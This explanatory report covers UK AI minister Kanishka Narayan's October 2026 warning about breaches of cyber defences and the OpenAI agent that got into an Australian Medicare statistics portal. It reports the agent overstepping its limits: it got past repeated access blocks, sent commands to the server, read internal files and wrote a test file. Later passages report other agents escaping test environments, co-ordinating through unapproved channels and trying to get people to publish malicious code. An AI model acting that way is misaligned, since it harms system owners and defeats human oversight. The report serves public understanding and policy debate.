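# Kanishka Narayan's October 2026 warning about AI agents and UK cyber defences

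## Who gave the warning, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the United Kingdom's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, said in a speech at Imperial College London that a breach of the country's cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable". His example was an AI agent from OpenAI that had entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, and Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

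Narayan spoke at Base One, Imperial's space for new technology ventures at Old Oak in west London. Carrillo's article for the college's student newspaper, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (2026), reported the warning and an appeal to AI developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot control. Rediff published the warning in India the same day in *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026), which was based on news agency copy.

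### The minister

Narayan has been the Labour MP for Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, since July 2024. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, he joined the government on 7 September 2025 as Minister for AI and Online Safety, a junior post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's description of the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, included the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models. He had been dealing with the institute's work for thirteen months when he spoke at Imperial.

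Narayan was promoted on 20 July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was abolishing the department and moving its work elsewhere. He became a Minister of State, one rank up, with a post split between the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the government from the centre, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* reported that no UK minister for AI had sat at the cabinet table before. In *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the government names Narayan among those who "will attend Cabinet", while Bridget Phillipson, the Minister for Women and Equalities, remains "a full member". Rediff slightly overstated his position by calling him a "Cabinet minister". In the speech transcribed officially as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan tied Burnham's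 decision to give him the seat to the public's expectation that the government take the risks of AI seriously.

Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* describes a 36-year-old who moved from Bihar in India to Cardiff at the age of eight, won a bursary to Eton, studied at Oxford and Stanford, and worked in banking and the civil service before entering Parliament. In the article, he complained that Britain had "basically sat out the tech revolution" of the past fifteen years. He oversees a £500 million fund for British AI start-ups, and his portfolio also includes data centres and the spread of AI through the economy. A minister with that job has little to gain from frightening people away from AI, which lends the warning some weight. However, he gave it on the day he announced new security measures, so he had a reason to stress the danger they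 address.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent keeps working on its own, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which the UK's cyber security agency co-signed, describes agents as relying on large language models to reason, plan, make decisions and take actions without a human stepping in. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more text, including computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

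A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a web page or delete a file. It becomes part of an agent when fairly ordinary software gives it a set of tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, and carries out the commands it writes. A person types in a goal, and the model writes a first step, such as a request to open a particular page. The software carries out the request and adds the result, such as the page or an error message, to the text the model reads next. The model then uses that result to write the next step. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model reports that the task is complete, the agent reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody stops it. The steps run without a person's approval unless the operator has set the agent up to require it for each one.

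*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, described a series of incidents over the summer in much the same way. The operators set a task, usually with some details of the environment or some rules. The agent then worked for hours or days with little or no further human involvement, and it alone decided how to do the task.

Instructions and technical controls can both restrain an agent. An instruction is a written rule about what the model must not do. Models mostly follow instructions, but nothing enforces them. A technical control limits what the agent can do, for example by withholding a password, blocking access to a network, or confining the agent to a sealed-off computing environment called a sandbox. It works whatever the model writes, provided somebody has configured it properly.

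A low-stakes example shows how an agent can overstep its limits without being told to. Suppose the secretary of a gardening club asks an agent to chart the club's membership over ten years, using the annual reports on the club's website. The agent finds links to every report except the one for 2019. The web addresses of the other nine differ only in the year, so the agent tries the same address with "2019" in it, and the report opens. The committee had removed the link because that year's report listed members' home addresses, but it never deleted the file. The agent takes the membership figure, finishes the chart and tells the secretary the work is complete.

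Nobody asked the agent to open a withdrawn document or told it not to. Its goal specified what a finished job looked like, but not where the agent should stop. The agent treated the missing link as another obstacle, like a slow page or a misspelt address, and agents are useful mostly because they try other ways round obstacles. A human volunteer might well have guessed the address too, but might also have wondered why the link had gone.

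If the file also had a password, and the password was printed in an old newsletter elsewhere on the site, an agent that looks for whatever is missing and tries whatever might work could find the password and use it. Most people would then say it had broken in. This could happen without the software malfunctioning or anyone meaning harm. A step like this, which neither the agent's operator nor the system's owner permitted, is an *unauthorised agent action*. If it opens a system or data without permission, it is also a *breach*, however little damage follows.

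Security agencies have been writing about this kind of failure for some time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the full text of the joint guidance, sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege (what the agent's accounts allow it to do), design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In the gardening club example, the forgotten file and the vague instruction contributed as much to the failure as the agent's behaviour did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it asking organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or "was manipulated".

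An AI agent reads web pages and emails as it works, and all of that text goes into the same model that reads the operator's instructions. An outsider can therefore plant a sentence in a page, and the model can treat that sentence as a command. The outsider, not the operator, is to blame for this kind of manipulation.

### Three ways AI can figure in a breach

The gardening club's list of home addresses could get out in other ways. A burglar might tell an agent to use the website to find out where the members live. That agent could take exactly the same steps as the secretary's agent, including guessing the web address. Or the burglar might use a chatbot only to write a friendly email in the style of the club's chairman. He could then send it himself, and a helpful treasurer might reply with the list.

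The result for the members is the same in all three cases. The secretary's agent was given a harmless task and went beyond what anyone had permitted. The burglar's agent did what its user wanted. In the chatbot case, a person carried out the deception and the chatbot helped with the wording. Both of the burglar's schemes are *AI-enabled attacks*, meaning cyber attacks in which people use AI tools, whether or not an agent does part of the work. An attack using an agent that an outsider has manipulated also counts, because a person intended the harm even though the agent's operator did not.

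Directing an agent is hard to distinguish from taking advice from an AI tool in practice, because attacks vary in how much runs without a person. An attacker may have a model search for a weakness, break in by hand and then have an agent sort through the stolen files. It is easier to distinguish an attack from an unauthorised agent action, because the difference depends on whether anyone meant to get in.

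Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. For example, a surge in well-written fraudulent emails is not evidence that agents are overstepping their permissions more often. An unauthorised agent action does provide some evidence of what attackers could do. If an agent gets past a barrier during an innocent task, a person who wanted to get past that barrier could presumably have used a similar agent. But the action is not evidence of how many attackers are trying.

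The remedies also differ. In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that run agents to use sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. That is sensible advice for the club secretary, but the burglar will ignore it. The club has to rely on its own defences against him, and perhaps on the AI company's efforts to make its models refuse such requests. Deleting the 2019 report would have stopped both agents, but not the email to the treasurer if he kept a copy.

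The government draws this distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) named AI-enabled cyber attacks as a threat to businesses and public institutions, and dealt separately with serious incidents in which agents behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions. On the attackers' side, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' aims but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. The prediction that made the headlines, that defences "will be breached", is less precise because it doesn't specify who or what will breach them. Any of the gardening club's three misfortunes would make it true, though the Australian example resembles only the secretary's.

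The government also uses the term *loss of control*, which sounds like the same thing but means autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The secretary's agent didn't evade oversight, because nobody was watching it. An agent that hid its steps from a monitor, or kept running after its operator tried to shut it down, would fit the term much better. An unauthorised agent action may be a sign that such evasion is possible, but most of what can go wrong with an agent is far less serious.

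### Who answers for what

Two public bodies supply most of the British government's expertise on AI and cyber security. One of them, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation that studies the models and grew out of commitments made at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to its website, it tests leading systems before and after release, informs policymakers and researches ways to reduce the risks. It has more than a hundred technical staff and £66 million a year. Its research covers cyber misuse, including how much AI can help an attacker, and control, or how people can oversee a system that may not behave as they intend. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its government page, *AI Security Institute*.

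The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that specialises in communications. The NCSC's *What we do* describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, which has operated since 2016, publishes guidance for businesses and the public, and helps victims of attacks limit the harm and recover. Both the NCSC and AISI deal with AI agents. AISI can measure what a model is able to do in tests, and the NCSC advises organisations such as hospitals and ministries on what to let it access.

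Narayan is responsible for AI policy and AISI, but cyber security belongs to another minister, Liz Lloyd, a member of the House of Lords. Her official page, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, lists her as Minister for Space, Cyber and Regulatory Reform at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, responsible for both national and government cyber security. She also held the cyber role before the reorganisation. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* treated her reappointment as a sign that policy would stay steady even as the department responsible for it disappeared.

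Dan Jarvis co-ordinates national security policy from the Cabinet Office. He has been Security Minister since 21 July 2026 and was Defence Secretary for the six weeks before that. *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP* also lists "cyber security and crime" among his Home Office duties, which overlaps with Lloyd's remit, and he outranks her. He is also due to present the National Cyber Action Plan, the government's forthcoming approach to cyber security in the age of AI. Narayan's own list of responsibilities does not include cyber security, so Lloyd and Jarvis are mainly responsible for the defences that Narayan predicted would be breached.

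## What exactly did he say, and how did reports change it?

Narayan made his prediction in one sentence: "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached." Rediff's report, which came from the Press Trust of India news agency, included that sentence and some of his remarks about Australia. He said the Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise. He then added, "But the incident should concern us. It concerns me."

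By the next morning, two British publications had turned this into a forecast of a "major" attack, and one of them described the attack as certain. Three weeks later, Narayan made a second, broader prediction in different words, which is easy to confuse with the first.

### The three official texts

The government issued three texts on 12 October. The Cabinet Office published a press release at 11:14 am and a transcript of the speech just before 1 pm. Narayan also made a written statement to the House of Commons, and Baroness Twycross, a junior minister in the Cabinet Office, made the same statement in the Lords. The prediction comes from the speech, and the other two texts are worded more cautiously.

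In the speech, Narayan used the Industrial Revolution to introduce the dangers of AI. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. He concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. He also wanted "to convey honesty" about problems that start abroad, since Britain cannot cut itself off from the increasingly capable models that developers distribute openly. A prediction that the defences will fail fits this argument, because if some intrusions are going to succeed regardless of the law, the country needs people who can spot them and limit the damage.

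The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is milder. In its summary, the minister warns that the consequences of "failures or malicious use" of AI "could become far more serious" as systems grow more powerful and autonomous. This describes how bad an incident could be without predicting that one will happen. The release also quotes Narayan directly, again without a forecast, as aiming for Britain to be among "the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI.

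Officials probably wrote the release before he spoke, since it says he "will argue" for stronger defences, although the previous sentence reports his warning in the past tense. The release omits his prediction, which may have been missing from the draft they worked from, or they may have preferred not to advertise it. The Press Trust of India evidently used both the release and the speech, because its report includes the line about more serious consequences, almost word for word, directly above the prediction.

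In the written statement, the most formal of the three, Narayan told MPs that the government must prepare for "the possibility of serious incidents" involving AI agents, and that the risk was growing. He did not predict a breach or mention Medicare in the statement.

Narayan told an audience at Imperial that a breach was "likely", while his written statement to Parliament raised only the "possibility" of incidents in which agents "cause serious harm". The two are consistent, because a breach may do no harm at all. Some journalists took the odds he had given for a breach and applied them to something much worse.

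### What the sentence commits him to

Narayan's "if not" could mean that a breach was likely and perhaps certain, or that it was likely but avoidable. Often only the speaker's tone of voice shows which is meant. He probably meant the former, which is the more usual sense. Either way, he asserted only that a breach was "likely", not that it was "inevitable", and he softened even "likely" with "it seems".

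It is also unclear whose defences he meant. Elsewhere in the speech, "our" refers to the country in "our own borders" but to the government in "our central vulnerability-monitoring service", which comes from a passage quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The Australian comparison favours the narrower meaning, the government's defences, because the agent there got into a government portal. Most reporters wrote simply of "the UK". The prediction is bolder if he meant the government, because Britain has many companies, some with poor security, and a breach of one of them is much more likely than a breach of a ministry.

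The sentence contains no date, so nobody can ever show that it was wrong. It also sets no minimum level of harm and names no target, so a minor incident could make it true. If "our own" covers local government, the prediction would come true if a criminal tricked a council clerk into giving up a password and downloaded a list of parking permits, even if AI played no part. Criminals get into British organisations often enough that, read this way, Narayan was hardly predicting anything, and an AI minister would have had little reason to put that in a speech.

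The passage about Australia narrows the meaning of Narayan's warning. White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics service on 18 June while researching health statistics, and that the department responsible learned of it by email on 10 September. Nobody had told the agent to break in. The phrase "our own" defences also implies a contrast with somebody else's, which had already failed. So Narayan was talking at least partly about an agent going somewhere that nobody had allowed it to go. A fair paraphrase is that something like the Australian breach will probably happen in Britain.

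Narayan himself linked his prediction to the Australian Medicare case, and the journalists who did the same were following his lead. He told the audience about the intrusion as an example of what Britain should expect. He said that it worried him, but he was careful to say that little harm had come to light.

Still, the Australian example is not conclusive, since Narayan never said that the breach would happen in the same way. The government's texts also made it easier to confuse an unauthorised agent action with an attack. The phrase "failures or malicious use" covers both an agent's mistake and a criminal's plan, and the ambition to be hard to "attack" is about people who mean harm. The Australian agent was not attacking anyone in that sense. A journalist working quickly from the press release could easily conclude that the whole announcement was about hackers.

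### What reporters kept and what they added

Imperial's student newspaper stayed closest to Narayan's wording. Carrillo wrote that he had warned that a breach of UK cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", omitting only his "seems". She mentioned the Medicare case in the next paragraph, as one sign of "global concern over AI safety", together with calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down. She reported what happened in Australia, including that there was no evidence of access to patient records, but not that Narayan himself had used the case to illustrate his warning.

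Woollacott (2026) made the comparison in the first sentence of *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, an article for the technology site IT Pro. She kept "likely, if not inevitable" but applied those words to the UK falling victim to a "major cyber attack similar to" the Australian breach. "Attack" suggests an intent to break in, but OpenAI had not intended its agent to do so. "Major" is hard to reconcile with similarity to an incident in which, as far as the Australian government knew, nobody's medical records had been opened, and Narayan's words support only the similarity.

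The word "major" appears elsewhere in the official texts. The Cabinet Office wrote in the press release that a "major incident involving AI agents" could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The government was explaining why it needed new plans, and it did not say how likely such an incident was. Woollacott may have taken the word from the release. She clearly had a copy, because she quotes Narayan on Britain's "technological capabilities", which is the release's wording, while the transcript has "technical capabilities".

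Ingham (2026), in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*, changed his warning the most. Her report for the magazine Business Matters said Narayan had warned that a major "AI-powered" cyberattack on the UK was "inevitable". His phrase was "likely, if not inevitable", so she presented the upper end of his estimate as the whole estimate. "AI-powered" also suggests that people would use AI to carry out the attack deliberately, but in the recent incident Ingham mentions, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Anyone relying on her article would expect a large, deliberate attack that was certain to come, whereas Narayan had spoken of a probable breach and given an example that was unintended and did little known harm.

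Lack of space explains some of this, since "it seems likely, if not inevitable" is too long for a headline. Even Rediff, which printed the full sentence, has "inevitable cyber attack on UK" in the article's web address. Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, shortened the phrase to "likely" for TechRadar, which was the better choice because that was what Narayan had actually asserted. The headline also uses his own verb, "breached". According to the article's summary line, Narayan wanted more done about "unauthorized" activity by AI agents, which fits the Australian example much better than "cyberattack" does. The headline and summary line are a better guide to his prediction than the opening of Ingham's article.

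Muncaster quoted the speech at length in Infosecurity Magazine, but he left out the prediction and concentrated on the measures Narayan announced. His readers work in security, where people routinely plan for some intruders to get through. A minister's statement that defences will probably fail at some point may not have been news to them.

### The second prediction, on 3 November

Narayan had been talking about stronger defences before the Imperial speech. At Labour's conference in late September, Kamal Ahmed of Fortune asked him about a public warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Narayan replied that people inside the laboratories deserved to be taken seriously when they were very worried, but that it took some "quite significant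 and severe" leaps of logic to make the danger existential (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

His own, more immediate worries were a rise in cyber security risks, AI tools that could increase biochemical risks, and models that go beyond what humans asked them to do. Two weeks before the speech, then, he listed hacking and overstepping models as separate problems. His advice to countries in general was to "harden and build your defenses", and he told Ahmed that testing models was good but "clearly insufficient". By 12 October he had turned this advice into a forecast about Britain. His example, a security breach in Australia caused by a model that overstepped, combined two of the worries he had listed.

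Narayan spoke at the Bloomberg Tech event in London on 3 November. Stan's *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report, quotes him: "I worry about the cybersecurity risks because it's here now," and "A cyber breach incident is extremely likely in the UK ..." He also said neither the government nor businesses were ready for one. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had received another £120 million in the latest budget, as part of the response. He would not say how long the institute would keep its early access to new American models, saying only that "Nothing is a particular guarantee in the world of AI."

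This was a new, broader statement. In October he had spoken of "our own cyber defences", which might have meant only the government's, but now he explicitly included private companies. He also sounded surer, saying "extremely likely" rather than "seems likely", although he no longer mentioned inevitability. The larger change was in the kind of event he described, since his sentence about a breach doesn't mention AI or agents, and nothing in the quoted remarks ties it to Australia.

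The news that day was mostly about human adversaries. A few hours earlier Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, had called British firms "willfully blind" to threats from Russia, Iran and China. The day before, a suspected hack of supermarket freezers had hit stores across Europe, and Horne said it had affected a few British firms. An audience with those stories in mind would naturally have taken "a cyber breach incident" to mean a hack by criminals or a foreign state.

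Stan brought AI back in as background. She wrote that hackers were thought to be using AI tools to speed up their attacks and, in the same paragraph, that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had broken out of test environments over the summer and breached outside websites. Only the use of AI by hackers has much to do with the threats Horne was describing. The paragraph could give the impression that Narayan had repeated his October warning about agents, but he doesn't do so in the remarks she quotes.

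Reporting made the November prediction stronger, much as it had the October one. Stan's headline calls the breach "serious", and her opening says "soon". Neither word is in the remarks she quotes. Narayan may have used them elsewhere on stage, but the sentence she quotes gives no date and applies to a minor breach as well as a serious one.

His comment about readiness is more informative than his warning that breaches are extremely likely, because almost any large country can expect breaches in both sectors. Saying that neither sector is ready is a judgement about how Britain would cope, and an awkward one for a cabinet-level minister who had announced new protections three weeks earlier. But published reports only paraphrased this comment, and "not ready" could mean anything from a shortage of specialist staff to hospitals without working backups.

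The two predictions would also come true in different circumstances. If a criminal gang used stolen passwords to lock a hospital's records, that would fulfil Narayan's November prediction about the public sector, even if nobody had used AI. It would also fit the literal wording of the October sentence, but it would be very different from the Australian case he had used to explain it.

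## What happened in the Australian Medicare incident?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes. The agent read some internal files and left at least one file of its own on the server. OpenAI noticed about eight weeks later and told the Australian government four weeks after that. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

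Most accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. That article gives the fullest chronology so far, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

### What the agent did

OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the incident happened during "internal training and evaluation". No customer had asked for the research. In training, a developer gives a model many practice tasks and adjusts the model according to how well it does them. In evaluation, the developer only scores the results. Some of these tasks use the live internet, so an internal exercise could reach a real government server. According to Information Age, the agent lacked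 the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* describes the agent getting past repeated access blocks there. Albanese gave a similar account at his press conference, saying the agent tried different techniques until one worked (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

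Anyone can use the portal to request a table of figures without logging in. The server should accept only these requests, but the agent also used the page to send it commands. OpenAI later told Services Australia that its model could get the server to "carry out instructions" submitted through this public page without logging in.

The OpenAI agent made a server do something its owner never intended, which most security specialists would call hacking if a person did it. It went further than the gardening club's agent, which guessed the address of a file anyone could have opened.

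According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent used this access to read parts of internal program files and settings and to obtain a list of files. It also created "a small test file" on the server and read it back. Human intruders often do this to find out how much control they have. The file was probably harmless, but it showed that the agent could change things on the server as well as read them.

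### What it did not reach

Several reports used the phrase "hacked Medicare" in their headlines, including SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Another headline, on the page of Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), described the model hacking Medicare and then using a "public inbox to alert government", as if the agent had reported itself. Australians who saw only the headlines could reasonably have worried about their medical history or bank details.

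The Medicare portal publishes totals, such as how often doctors claimed for a particular service in a particular state. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that it exists to give researchers, journalists and anyone else data to download. The sensitive material is instead in the systems that process claims and pay people. Services Australia handles personal information on more than 27 million Australians and also runs welfare and child support payments, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The headlines suggested a break-in at the patient and payment systems, though they were not strictly false, because "Medicare" is the name of the whole scheme.

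An intruder on a statistics server can sometimes reach more sensitive systems, either through a connection from the server or with a password stored in a settings file, so it matters that the agent read some settings. OpenAI said it had found no sign in its review that the model had seen patients' records, other personal details or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Albanese said the government had found no evidence that anyone's personal information had been accessed, or of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. SBS News quoted him adding "at this stage", since the investigation was still under way.

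The finding on patient records is probably right, although neither statement proves that nothing else happened. The statements rest on different evidence, because OpenAI has records of what the agent did and the government can examine its own servers. OpenAI had an interest in making the incident look small. Albanese was publicly criticising the company and had less reason to protect it, although he would also have wanted to reassure people about Medicare.

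### Twelve weeks of silence, then two more

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It turned up in a review of "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, which the company began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, using an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. The email had five paragraphs and ended with "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, which probably describes the same channel, tells people to report cyber attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber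 intelligence agency, instead.

Staff checked the inbox once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and found it at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the agency's cyber security team began checking whether the weakness was real, and its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. The team confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September, and Services Australia informed the Signals Directorate the same day.

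The wording of the email may partly explain this pace. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability", and security teams regularly get messages like that from strangers who have spotted a bug. The team took the usual first step of checking that the bug existed. But OpenAI had also reported in the same email that its own model had already used the bug to get in, which called for a faster response than a bug report does.

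The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia's security staff, but the Guardian reports that the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. Albanese announced it the next day, New York time.

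OpenAI gave two explanations for its part in the delay. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026), for *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, that the company had not notified the government for three months because it had not known about the breach. That explains the delay up to mid-August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, better explained the remaining four weeks when he told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

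Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, although its security operations centre works around the clock. At the same hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Ax Sharma, a researcher at Manifold Security, told Coker that the slow detection on both sides was the main lesson of the case. He argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies could not see what its own agent was doing at the time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

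### Where the government and OpenAI differ

At first, Albanese's and OpenAI's accounts seemed to differ most on whether the agent had written files. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. In its statement to the press that day, OpenAI said only that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Novaknown therefore treated Albanese's claim as an allegation that OpenAI had not corroborated.

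OpenAI had corroborated it two weeks earlier in its email. When the email became public later in September, most of this disagreement disappeared. The accounts still differ on whether the agent wrote one small test file, as OpenAI said, or several files, as Albanese's plural suggests. The press statement was also narrower than the email, because it mentioned the names of internal files but not that the agent had read portions of program files and settings. The statement said "included", so it was not false, but it made the incident sound milder than what the company had already told the agency.

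Albanese called the incident a hack, while OpenAI wrote in its apology that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later, Kwon said "in ways they were not directed to" in an opening statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). "Not authorised to" refers to the website owner's permission, while "not directed to" refers to OpenAI's instructions. Both are true of the Medicare case, which makes it a clear example of an unauthorised agent action. "Not directed to" is the milder admission, because an agent does many harmless things that nobody specifically directed.

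Albanese said the situation was "obviously unacceptable" and that he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He objected to the intrusion, to how late the notice came and to the way it arrived. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's Kwon apologised and said the response "was not good enough", but described the breach itself as "not super-sophisticated".

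He presumably meant that the agent had not shown any alarming new skill. But an unsophisticated break-in is hardly better news for the owner of a government website, because it means an intruder did not need to be especially skilled to get in.

### Reviews, taskforces and the police

Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to cyber incidents involving AI. He said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. In early October ministers were still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. By early December the government does not appear to have published the review's conclusions or announced whether it would refer the matter to police.

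A prosecution would be difficult because offences of unauthorised access generally require a person who meant to get in and knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this access, or known about it until August. A British prosecutor would face a similar problem under the Computer Misuse Act.

The Australian government set up a taskforce in response to the breach, and OpenAI has a separate one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company would pay for a local response taskforce and for improvements to Australian cyber defences. The article also called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reported that OpenAI had named four agencies whose sites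 its models had accessed in June. OpenAI disclosed another agency within days.

The incident's most lasting result may be legislation. The government is considering a rule requiring companies to report AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one. Information Age expects the breach to help Labor make the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty to report would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the eight weeks before that, when nobody knew enough to report.

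### Does the comparison with Britain hold?

Narayan used this case to support his prediction that Britain's defences would "likely" fail too. It supports that prediction well for a similarly modest breach. The question the agent was researching was the only part of its route that depended on Australia. British public bodies also publish statistics through websites that anyone can query. The NHS, for example, publishes detailed figures on what doctors prescribe and what it costs. If OpenAI's exercise had been about British medical spending, the agent would presumably have gone to British sites, and some of them may well have had a weakness too.

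British users cannot access the internal agent that did this, but that offers little protection, because the agent ran on OpenAI's side and could reach a British website over the ordinary internet as easily as it reached the Australian one. Advice to British organisations on running their own agents safely would not have helped either, because an American company ran this agent and the Australian agency only owned a site it visited.

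The failure to detect the breach is also relevant to the UK. Services Australia, a large agency that protects very valuable data, missed an intruder on one of its less important servers. There is no obvious reason to expect a British council or health body to do better with a similar site.

Two things weaken the comparison. OpenAI has changed its practices since June, and Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon told the committee it had new measures to prevent a repeat. If they work, an exact repeat by an OpenAI agent is now less likely. Anthropic, which has had incidents of its own elsewhere, told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. This suggests that such incidents are not common to every large developer's agents, at least in Australia.

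It is impossible to tell from this case how often agents do this. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and found a handful of Australian government sites. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many of those runs met a block on a government website and how many of those agents then gave up. OpenAI does not seem to have published either number. With so many runs, even a rare event can happen regularly. If one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce about twenty break-ins.

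The case also does not show how an agent would fare against systems that hold patient records or make payments. The portal was open to the public by design, and its owner had less reason to protect it heavily. The agent did not get into the claims systems, but this is weak evidence that it could not have. Its task was about spending and needed only totals, so it may never have tried.

Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. He said agents had caused this breach by accident, but others could use them to do the same thing intentionally. A criminal who wanted patient records would direct an agent at the systems that hold them and keep trying. The same agent tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed to get past its defences, which is one small piece of evidence about how such an attack might go.

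## Was Medicare an isolated case?

Medicare was not an isolated case. On 7 September 2026, five weeks before the Imperial speech, Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such incidents. He did not mention Medicare, which OpenAI did not disclose to the Australian government until 10 September.

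The chair of the Commons science committee had already written to Narayan on 4 September to ask for an update. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), began with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July.

### What Narayan told Parliament

Narayan said that agents had got past technical controls and into real systems they were not supposed to reach. Some had set up unapproved channels to co-ordinate with each other, in one case involving hundreds of agents over several days. Agents had also tried to get real people to do things the operators never intended, such as putting malicious code on the internet.

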